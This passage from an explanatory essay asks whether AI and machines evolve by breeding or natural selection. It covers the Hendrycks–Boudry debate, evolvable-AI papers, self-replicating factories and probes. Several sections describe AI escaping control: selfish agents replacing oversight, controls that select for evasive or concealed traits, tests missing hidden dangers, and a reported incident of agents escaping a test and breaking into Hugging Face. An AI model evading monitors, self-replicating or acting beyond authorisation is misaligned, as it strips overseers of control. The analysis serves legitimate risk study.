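| What is scarce? | Buyers' money and factory space | Developers' time and computing | Computing for new agents and tests |
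| What decides which copies persist? | Makers and buyers | Developers who choose which models to adapt | Tests and rules that researchers set |
| Does adaptation accumulate? | Yes, though fashion also drives change | Laufer and colleagues did not measure this | Yes, over 80 rounds |

### From clear cases to marginal ones

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith gives a way to grade these cases. Some populations that meet the three basic conditions for evolution are far better than others at producing complex adaptations. In the clearest cases, which he calls paradigm cases, offspring inherit traits reliably, small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and reproductive success depends mainly on individuals' own features. Marginal cases meet the basic conditions only loosely or in part.

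He also treats reproduction as a matter of degree. A bacterium divides using its own machinery, while a virus needs a cell to copy it. He calls the virus's method scaffolded reproduction, and doesn't think that relying on it excludes viruses from evolution.

A car model is a marginal case of an evolving lineage. Individual cars have no offspring, so a population of cars doesn't meet the basic requirement for evolving. The design is a better candidate because it has successors that resemble it. But engineers borrow from so many other designs that nobody could count a design's offspring exactly, and a company may replace a model for reasons unrelated to how good it is.

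Fine-tuned models fall somewhere between lines of designed machines and evolving lineages. A fine-tuned model has a recorded parent, inherits that parent's weights and can have offspring that can be counted. Developers and their computers do the copying, much as a cell copies a virus. On average, models on Hugging Face also meet the comparative standard for heredity, at least in their labels, because children resemble their parents much more than they resemble random models. It is less clear how far a model's own qualities determine its number of offspring, because developers may choose it for its licence or its maker's reputation.

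A digital organism in Tierra or Avida is much closer to the clearest examples of evolving lineages. Its offspring inherit almost all its code, and its own instructions largely determine how quickly it reproduces. But it still depends on the simulator for a processor, and small changes to its code often have large effects because many mutations are fatal.

### The speed of blind, learned and directed change

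Lo and Zhao compare how quickly populations adapt under three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviours stay fixed and better-adapted lineages outgrow the others. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In "agent-directed" evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, choosing how many to try, and keep the best one.

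In the model, every individual in a generation chooses between actions A and B, and the environment rewards only one of them. Those who chose it reproduce and the rest have no offspring. Suppose A succeeds with probability *p*. A lineage then grows fastest in the long run if a share *p* of its members choose A, since a lineage in which everyone makes the same choice will die out the first time that choice fails. If a share *f* choose A instead, the lineage loses an average amount of growth in each generation equal to

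R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret". In their main example, A's chance of success suddenly changes from 40% to 60%. Most of the population still has *f* = 0.4, which suited the old conditions, so *R* is 0.081 and this majority grows about 8% more slowly per generation than it could. Only one individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage suited to the new conditions.

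Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap between old and ideal behaviour in each generation. In the agent-directed case, each variant first closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as well. Simulations gave these average times:

| Growth regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
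|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the better lineage starts so rare. If it made up one tenth of the population at the start, Darwinian adaptation would take about 60 generations to reach 1%, instead of 145. Learners don't have to wait for a rare type to spread, because they can improve the common one.

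Lo and Zhao prove that the long-run ranking holds if learning closes a share of the gap greater than 1 − e^(−R) per generation, where *R* is the initial growth regret of the old behaviour. In this example, the threshold is 7.8%. If learning closed a smaller share, Darwinian change would have the higher long-run rate, although it could still take longer to reach a given target if the better type started out rare.

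Agent-directed evolution ranks above Lamarckian evolution partly because the model assumes that agents have all the benefits of learning plus a search in which every variant moves in the right direction. The model also leaves out mutation, so a Darwinian population without the better behaviour could never acquire it. It measures speed in generations and ignores time and resources. Trying ten variants instead of one saves only 2.3 generations on the way to 1%, but requires ten times as many trials in each generation. The figures therefore illustrate why foresight can help, but they can't be used to predict how much faster real machines would adapt.

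Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents approach that target just as quickly as they would a correct one, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. Natural selection can still correct the mistake, because the lineage with the right behaviour leaves more offspring, but this may take a long time. If the evaluator aims for 55% choosing A instead of 60%, the correct lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation and would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to half the population.

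### If machines designed their successors

If machines designed their own successors, foresight would still guide the changes they made. They could also borrow from other machines or revive old designs, so a family tree might fit their history even less well than it fits the history of cornets. Neither difference would prevent natural selection, which doesn't require random variation or a fixed number of parents.

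Reproduction would change if machines could build and pay for their own copies, because a design could then spread without a factory owner or developer choosing to make more of it. Selection would also change if people no longer set the tests. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as going further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because they can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Lo and Zhao note that Farmer and Belin suggested in 1991 that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Researchers disagree about how much control people still have in today's AI industry.

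A machine that chose among possible successors would be doing something like selective breeding. If it also had to compete for energy, materials or money, its choices would affect how many descendants it had. A lineage that used misleading tests to choose its successors would build worse ones and, other things being equal, leave fewer of them. Natural selection would then act on how well machines designed and tested their successors, as well as on the designs themselves.

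Foresight could replace selection only if machines could reliably predict which of their successors would do well. This would be hard if their competitors were also redesigning themselves, because a successor would compete with machines that did not exist when its parent designed it.

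## Whether today's AI systems are bred by people or shaped by natural selection

AI companies release new models every few months and copy whatever makes a rival's model successful. This looks like evolution and could be either natural selection or selective breeding, which tend to produce different traits. For example, wolves survive by looking after themselves, while dogs, which people breed, survive mostly by pleasing them.

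### Competition between AI companies

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety started the current dispute with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition will cause natural selection to shape AI more than developers' intentions do, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

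*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. The word doesn't imply feelings. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI systems would count as selfish even if it didn't aim to expand AI systems' influence.

Hendrycks thinks AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems, some spread more widely than others, and later systems keep features of the successful ones. In his hypothetical example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its own only not to get caught. The competitor's agent has more options, so it sometimes earns more, and other companies must copy it or lose business. After months without needing to correct their agents, companies stop checking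 them. Later they give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AI systems develop the next generation, and people lose influence over its traits. A careful developer couldn't prevent this alone, because less careful ones would outcompete it.

Hendrycks also expects the change to be fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years. A variant with a 5% advantage per generation takes 94 generations to grow from 1% of a population to half. That would take 94 years at one generation a year, but less than two years at one a week.

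The story's weakest assumption is that the less restricted agent earns more overall. Extra options help only if the agent judges the risks well, and a company whose agent gets caught may pay fines and lose customers.

### Who controls reproduction

Samuel Butler, an English novelist, predicted in 1863 that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that so far people have domesticated machines instead.

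Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies inherit their parents' temperament, and breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore think Hendrycks changes definitions partway through his argument. He uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, but then predicts selfishness, which they expect only from "blind" selection, where nobody is choosing.

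Hendrycks had argued in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. This is true of whether a population evolves, but Boudry and Friederich seem right that the distinction matters for predicting which traits will evolve.

Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. People decided to build GPT-5, whereas GPT-4 did not compete with other models and make varied copies of itself to produce it. Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

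Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing time or money. Such systems would be like feral animals, which have escaped and breed without human control. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about whether competition between companies is enough to make AI systems this dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich's main counterexample is aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed. Passengers want safe flights, regulators demand them, and an airline that neglects safety can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because engineers don't fully understand how it works. But farmers bred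 crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although some potato varieties became poisonous.

The comparison with aviation works best for dangers that customers face themselves. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to avoid unsafe airlines. An AI agent that cheats outsiders may benefit the company that uses it, so the company has less reason to choose a more honest one. In such cases, safety depends more on regulators and courts than on customers.

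### Evolvable AI and the limits of domestication

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines it as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. Tierra's programs, for example, evolved unplanned parasites, though only inside a simulation.

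Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think developers are moving towards an ecosystem scenario, though they do not claim that AI already evolves in the wild. They give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of this shift because its agents rewrite their own code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still choose the tests that determine which of those agents have offspring.

The three researchers also doubt that domestication would keep people in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives one reason. Breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent. Each successful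 round of breeding would therefore narrow the intelligence gap that control largely depends on.

Boudry responds with the example of chess computers, which programmers have improved for decades. These computers now easily beat every human player and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

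A chess program can only choose moves, though. Developers want agents to write code and operate computers, and in tests, agents with these skills have already broken into vulnerable machines and copied models to them. Selecting for useful agents therefore also selects for some of the skills an agent would need to escape. Boudry is right that the ability to escape doesn't imply a tendency to escape. But even very simple organisms can manipulate others, as the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects, so a dangerous replicator might not need much intelligence or any drive to dominate.

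Another reason for doubt is that people can download many models and change them. Even if a company selects for obedience, a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers developed medieval crops without a central plan. When a company makes cigarettes more addictive, the harm results from its pursuit of profit, and he would say the same of AI that criminals adapt for attacks. He also expects breeders with different aims to pull AI in different directions, which should make a single selfish type less likely.

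Boudry's description fits the models on Hugging Face, where developers decide what to copy. His prediction of diversity is less certain, because the models' family trees show that independent developers have changed licences and languages in the same directions. People can also change a breed without intending to, which Darwin called "unconscious selection". Owners who keep their best animals gradually alter the whole stock. If users kept the agents that finished the most tasks, and those agents were also the hardest to interrupt, users would unintentionally be breeding for resistance to interruption.

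### When control selects for escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also compare attempts to contain evolving AI with the use of antibiotics. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and imperfect controls on AI could likewise favour copies that evade them.

Suppose a million rogue agents each make three copies per generation and then stop running, and security software removes 95% of the copies. Each agent leaves an average of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 survivors. Now suppose that one agent in 10,000 has an inherited trait that lets half its copies escape detection. Agents with this trait leave an average of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 survivors each.

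| Generation | Ordinary agents | Resistant agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 22,498 | 225 | 22,723 |
| 4 | 506 | 506 | 1,012 |
| 6 | 11 | 1,139 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 0 | 332,526 | 332,526 |

The population falls by 99.9% in four generations, but by generation 23 there are more than a million agents again, all of them resistant to the defence.

Containment can still succeed without being perfect, as long as no variant leaves more than one surviving copy on average. If the software also removed 70% of the resistant agents' copies, each resistant agent would leave 0.9 survivors and both types would die out. Szathmáry's institute recommends "absolute and complete" human control of reproduction, which would be safer because nobody knows in advance how resistant the most resistant variant might be.

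Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral. He expects defenders to hold off rogue agents as they have held off computer viruses, with help from domesticated AI, and he points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. These precedents are only partly reassuring. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them. Software needs computers and electricity, so it would depend on people only while people maintained both.

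A reader of Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and lick people because they inherited traits that breeders had selected. The first AI systems to escape might similarly remain helpful. Their helpfulness probably wouldn't last if it no longer affected how many copies they left. In Hintze's lineages of language models, parts of the genome that didn't affect selection decayed.

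### The July 2026 exchange

In July 2026 Boudry published a shorter version of his case in the same journal. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thought the paper overstated how close it was. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures.

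Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 3,000 tasks has a 97% chance of seeing no such failure. If copies of the model then perform a million tasks a day, they will fail dangerously about ten times daily.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this carries some risk but says breeders have always worked this way, choosing animals by their appearance and behaviour without understanding their genes. Misjudging a model could do more damage than misjudging a dog's temperament, however, because the same fault may be present in millions of running copies rather than in one animal.

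The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a deceptive AI system could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including reproduction with inherited variation. Boudry thinks today's models only imitate the deception in human writing. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more offspring, but he sees no similar advantage for a deployed language model that deceives people. When a model appears deceptive, its developers usually retrain it, which should make such behaviour rarer. He and Friederich had also argued that a model would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so concealment can't explain how it became selfish.

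Selection can favour concealed traits even if models don't plot to survive their tests, so this reply only counters the idea that they plot. Suppose tests remove 90% of the models with an obvious dangerous trait, 10% of those with a less visible version, and no harmless models. The less visible version would still spread if another advantage, such as better scores on the tasks developers care about, gave it over 11% more descendants than harmless models (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), while the obvious version would need over ten times as many. Testing therefore protects against hidden traits only while those traits bring little benefit, and Müller and colleagues expect some conflict between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it.

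Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence governments should need before acting. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm that caution can do. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about how urgent the threat is.

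### What would show that people had lost control

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would ask of any AI system, including the software around the model, whether it has five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist in later copies.
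- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Rewards, test scores, market success or the ability to evade removal favour some variants.
- It can act on its surroundings, for instance through a web browser, cloud servers or robots.

They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, covering changes to prompts, memories, tools and models. They would allow release only under six conditions. Agents could not obtain cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant and be able to revoke it, run agents in isolation, keep independent logs of risky actions, and test whether agents can still be shut down in unfamiliar situations. These conditions would help a regulator decide what to forbid and what to require, but they don't specify how much copying or inherited variation is too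 much. The list of five properties doesn't settle the dispute either, because a system could have all five while people still chose every parent, as in selective breeding.

To settle it, researchers would need to know what happens to the copies when people stop choosing:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A trait spreads because developers keep the models with the best test scores | Deliberate breeding |
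| A trait spreads because many users copy agents they like, without aiming for that trait | Unconscious breeding |
| Copies keep multiplying after people stop approving or making them | People have lost control of reproduction |
| Among such copies, an inherited trait spreads because it helps its bearers leave more copies | Natural selection by the environment |

Computer worms already multiply without anyone's approval, but as far as researchers know, people write their new abilities, so loss of control alone does not show natural selection. The strongest evidence would be an inherited trait that became more common while people were trying to remove it, as antibiotic resistance does. Researchers could test for natural selection safely by letting agents copy themselves on a sealed network, recording which agent produced which, and later running the descendants against saved copies of their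 ancestors. If the descendants reliably left more copies than their ancestors under the same conditions, and no person had chosen the parents or written the changes, the agents would have adapted by natural selection.

A reader of Boudry's second essay argued that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. This is good evidence that agents can act together in ways their developers did not authorise. But the figures don't show natural selection, which would require some agents to leave more copies than others because of differences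 their copies inherited.

### A major transition, or a merger with people

The title of the April 2026 paper warns of a "new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced this idea in 1995. They meant changes in how living things store and pass on information, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains. Many of these changes also turned separate organisms into parts of a larger one. The complex cells of animals and plants, for example, arose when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, and eventually neither could reproduce without the other. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), only seven or eight such transitions have happened in nearly four billion years.

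Self-copying AI would store inherited information in a new form and could change it on purpose, which is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry speak of a transition and a possible "Life 2.0". It would fit less well with the other part of the idea, that a transition joins separate organisms into a larger one, because a population of programs that reproduced independently of people would not do this. Critics have made the same objection to including human language on the original list of transitions.

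Paul Rainey, who studies microbial evolution at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, has proposed an evolutionary transition in which humans and AI merge. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he considered what would happen if every child received a copy of an AI system that had adapted to the child's parents. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would inherit both. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the combination.

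Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds two other possibilities. AI that never reproduces could still change which people have the most children by influencing how people communicate and make decisions. Or AI lineages that reproduce independently could form partnerships with people, much as separate species do with each other. He thinks businesses might also become able to reproduce. If an AI system contained a company's routines and knowledge, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit staff and create a similar company. Companies would then compete partly on how reliably they produced similar companies, and would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's routines.

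This would change the dispute about control, because people could choose every step and still end up subordinate. The bacterium that became part of the complex cell lost most of its genes and is now the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, while the nucleus, which descends from the other partner, controls the cell. Rainey warns that people would not be guaranteed the controlling role just because they created AI.

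For natural selection to act on families' AI, children's AI would have to resemble their own parents' AI more than other families', but companies today update the same few models for everyone. If updates erased 10% of the inherited differences each year, about 7% would remain after 25 years, roughly one human generation. Businesses could copy their AI much more often, so selection seems more likely to start with them than with families. A press release from idw, a German science news service, on a 2025 paper by Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggests that the outcome depends less on technology than on how societies and institutions shape the relationship between humans and AI.

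### Competition for energy and chips

Evolving AI could also harm people without attacking or deceiving them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that people and AI share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert some of the resources people need to survive. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists energy, computing power and data among these shared resources.

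AI already uses a great deal of electricity and many computer chips. The largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to the research institute Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). At full power, it would use as much electricity as nearly 800,000 average American homes, at about 1.2 kilowatts each. The chipmaker Nvidia earned $89 billion of its $96.2 billion in quarterly revenue from data centres, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026).

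These figures show how much AI consumes, but they don't show that AI and people compete as two species do. Companies buy the electricity and chips because they expect customers to pay for AI, so people are still competing with each other over how to use these resources. The competition would be between replicators if AI agents obtained the resources themselves and used them to make more agents. Energy would then matter more than chips, because people need energy for food, heat and transport, while a shortage of AI chips mainly limits other AI.

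People can lose resources to something they control, however. Boudry and Friederich point out that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Farmers cleared land for cattle, so cattle took it from wild animals without going feral. People could likewise give AI a growing share of the world's electricity while still deciding which systems to copy, and the people left short of electricity might not be the ones who chose to give it to AI.

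## Self-replicating factories and interstellar probes

An AI agent that copied itself would still run on chips and electricity that people supply. To replicate without people, machines would have to mine ore, refine it and turn it into motors, solar cells and computers. Von Neumann left out mining and manufacturing by imagining his machine floating among ready-made parts. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group included both in its design for a factory on the Moon that would build more factories.

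### A factory that doubles every year

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and unpack itself. Robots would dig up the surrounding soil, and a chemical plant would extract useful elements from it. Other machines would cast and cut parts, assemble them and put up a roof of solar cells. After a year of setup, the seed would produce 100 tons of its own components every year, enough for one copy.

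Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the group picked 100 tons partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried that much, and partly because engineers could not shrink some of the equipment much further without redesigning it. One year was a trial value, and neither number came from a detailed design. Freitas and Zachary also estimate that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, but they call the figures for its components crude.

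If the first year is spent setting up and every factory then builds one copy of itself a year, one seed factory becomes 512 by the end of the tenth year. Growth is faster if all the factories work together on one copy at a time, because each new factory starts helping sooner. Ten years would then produce the equivalent of about 12,400 seed factories by Freitas and Zachary's formula, with an output of more than a million tons a year.

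*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites an estimate that a 100-ton lunar plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it never copied itself. If it could double itself every year, it would need 12 years of doubling and another year and a half of production.

### The parts that have to come from Earth

This growth depends on closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating machine can supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary also include control, since a factory that needs instructions from Earth is not fully independent. They report earlier estimates that space factories could make 90% to 96% of what they need. The rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

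A factory that makes all its own parts is hard to build because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose making each kind of part requires, on average, *r* new kinds of part. If *r* is 0.5, the full list of parts is twice as long as the original, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times as long. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and no factory can make all its own parts. Industry on Earth as a whole makes all its own machines, so a complete list must exist, but nobody knows how small a factory could be and still make everything on it.

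Rare elements cause a similar problem. NASA's group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. To get all its material from the soil, a design that used only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms, while one that used the 84 elements in the group's estimate for American industry would need 2,984. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms would supply 90% of the material, so most of the digging would be for the last 10%.

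If the factories import that last part instead, the imports limit growth. Suppose Earth sends 100 tons of vitamin parts a year, and factories double every year until these run short:

| Share of each factory that must come from Earth | New factories the shipment allows per year | Factories after 10 years | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,024 | 11,024 |
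| 4% | 25 | 157 | 407 |
| 10% | 10 | 76 | 176 |

If a factory could make only 96% of itself, there would be 407 factories after 20 years, compared with a million if it could make all of itself. The supply of vitamin parts, the ones the factories can't make, would limit growth no matter how much soil and sunlight remained.

Scarce imports would also affect how the factories evolved. If factories varied but received equal shares of the imported parts, a variant that needed half as many per copy could build twice as many copies. Selection would then favour greater closure, which would make the factories less dependent on the people who send the parts.

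### How NASA's group thought factories might evolve

In the basic plan, people would redesign later factories by remote control. But a factory left alone for long periods would have to find its own materials, repair itself and decide when to build copies. The group expected factories in different surroundings to grow different from one another, and thought their inherited programs would probably get longer with each generation.

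NASA's report includes a section on the "sociobiology of machines". If one machine neglected its assigned work to reproduce, its descendants could soon dominate the population. Machines that repaired their own kind and dismantled others would also spread, even if nobody had programmed them to prefer relatives. Once machines helped their relatives, an unrelated machine could gain by imitating the signals that relatives use, and selection would then favour machines that detected the imitation. The group thought sociobiological theories might apply better to machines than to people, because a machine's inherited program determines its behaviour more directly than genes determine a person's.

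This was reasoning by analogy with animals. In Tierra, self-copying programs later evolved into parasites and cheaters that exploited other programs, but nobody has tested the idea with factories. The report also points out that a factory's computer could update the description that the factory's offspring inherit, which would allow the Lamarckian inheritance that von Neumann had considered.

The group proposed several ways to limit the population. Each factory could carry a counter that stops reproduction after a set number of generations, people could cut its power by radio, or machines could become infertile when crowded. A counter works well only over a few generations. Suppose one copy in a million loses its counter. Ten doublings produce 1,023 copies, so the chance of any failure is about 0.1%. Thirty doublings produce about a billion copies and roughly a thousand failures, and those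 factories would keep multiplying after the others had stopped.

### Robots that reproduce with help

Physical machines are still far from NASA's design. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have built a robot that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Robots do help make other robots, but people and other factories supply the parts they don't make. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plant, planned for 1980, in which robots would build robots under about 100 human supervisors.

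*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which physical robots reproduced. In 2005, robots made of cube-shaped modules assembled replicas of themselves, but the replicas were identical, so they could not evolve. Later experiments gave robots a digital genome. A computer mutates one robot's genome or mixes the genomes of two, and 3D printers and robot arms then build the offspring. These later robots have heredity and variation but very little closure. No printer can yet make a whole robot, so the arms add batteries, motors, sensors and processors from a stock of ready-made parts.

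Other researchers have built robots that take the parts they need from each other. In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described magnetic-rod robots that can crawl, join into larger shapes and absorb more rods. In one trial, a pyramid-shaped robot added an extra rod, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two thirds faster. The robots cannot make new rods, so when one grows, it uses up parts that others could have had.

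Eiben and colleagues think people should set limits before the technology matures. They worry that robots could multiply until they exhausted local resources, evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned tasks, or become so capable that people left decisions to them. None of these risks requires human-level intelligence. Locusts, for example, cause famines through numbers alone.

Their main proposal is to allow reproduction only in one or a few centres. A centre could count the robots, test each new one, limit daily production and stop reproduction altogether. A centre that made 20 robots a day would add 7,300 a year, however quickly its robots could reproduce. But if a single robot escaped and its descendants doubled in number every month, they would outnumber all the centre's robots after 13 months.

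Eiben and colleagues consider such an escape very unlikely, but suggest a second safeguard, which is to keep closure incomplete by having people control the supply of an ingredient that robots need. This works only while robots cannot make the ingredient or take it from one another, and robots that could do either would have an advantage. The researchers consider it more realistic that robots would stop sharing the data that people use to monitor them. They also warn that values programmed into the first robots could change over the generations, so people would have to check the values of every newborn robot.

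### Why no probe has arrived

A self-replicating factory that could travel between stars would be a self-replicating probe. It would fly to a nearby star, build copies of itself from asteroids, and send them on to other stars. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used this idea to argue that no other technological civilisation exists in the Milky Way.

*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) sets out the argument that one probe would be enough to start a population that grows exponentially and reaches every star in the galaxy. Some estimates put the time needed at ten million years, a small fraction of the Earth's 4.5 billion. If even one civilisation had launched such a probe long ago, the probe's descendants should be here, but nobody has found any. This is a strong version of the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no sign of other civilisations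 when the galaxy has so many stars.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that intelligent beings would refuse to build such machines. They argued that copying errors could pass from generation to generation with unintended consequences, and that in the worst case the probes might convert a species and its technology into more probes. The worry makes sense because the machines could multiply quickly. If a single 100-ton machine and its copies doubled in number every year, they would together weigh as much as the Earth after 66 years. NASA's group calculated that travel times within a solar system would not slow such growth much.

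Even if the danger is real, some civilisations might still launch probes. Forgan objects that civilisations are not united, and that a small group with the right technology could break a ban. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each had a 99% chance of never launching a probe. The chance that none of them ever launched one would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Sagan and Newman's reply therefore works only if civilisations are rare or almost perfectly cautious.

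Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, finds no clear winner in the debate between Sagan and Tipler. In his summary, Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, the idea that the Earth is nothing special, and Tipler relied on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation.

### Would copying errors stop the probes?

Interstellar probes may break down before they get far. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors can build up in any self-replicating system whose components are not perfectly accurate. He concludes that, given finite resources and lifespans, even the best design leads to a runaway "error catastrophe". Each civilisation would then have only a small sphere of probes around it.

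A simple model, similar to one that the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed for cells, illustrates how errors in components can run away. Suppose a perfect machine makes 1% of its offspring's parts faulty, and each faulty part in a parent causes an average of *k* extra faulty parts in its offspring. If *f* is the faulty share in one generation, the share in the next is

0.01 + *k* × *f*

If *k* is 0.5, the share of faulty parts settles at 2% and the line can continue. If *k* is 1.2, the share reaches 26% after ten generations, and every part is faulty by the 17th.

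This differs from the error threshold, which concerns mistakes in an inherited description. For the description, engineers have a good remedy in error-correcting codes, which add redundant information so that a computer can find and repair mistakes. The simplest code stores several copies of every bit and goes with the majority. Suppose a probe's description is as long as that of NASA's seed factory, at 272 billion bits, and each stored bit independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong when the probe copies it:

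| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits per description after the vote | Wrong bits across 100 billion probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 27 trillion |
| 3 | 0.0000008 | 82,000 |
| 5 | 0.000000000000003 | 0.0003 |

Without error correction, the description would be more than 100 times too long for selection to preserve, even if the intact version reproduced ten times as fast as its mutants. Storing five copies of each bit reduces the chance of any error among 100 billion probes to about 1 in 3,700. This takes 170 gigabytes of memory, and more efficient codes need less.

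The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A burst of radiation that damaged all five copies, or a fault in the circuit that counts the votes, would defeat the code. Probes on long voyages would also have to repair their memories regularly, before errors accumulated. But these are engineering problems, and they give no reason to expect every civilisation to fail to solve them.

Codes don't fully answer Kowald, because a worn machine can build bad parts from a perfect description. But the machine can measure new parts against a standard that doesn't wear, such as the wavelength of laser light, and discard any that are the wrong size. An imprecise tool can also help make a more precise one. Toolmakers have long made flat surfaces by grinding three rough plates against each other in pairs. Methods like these keep *k* below 1.

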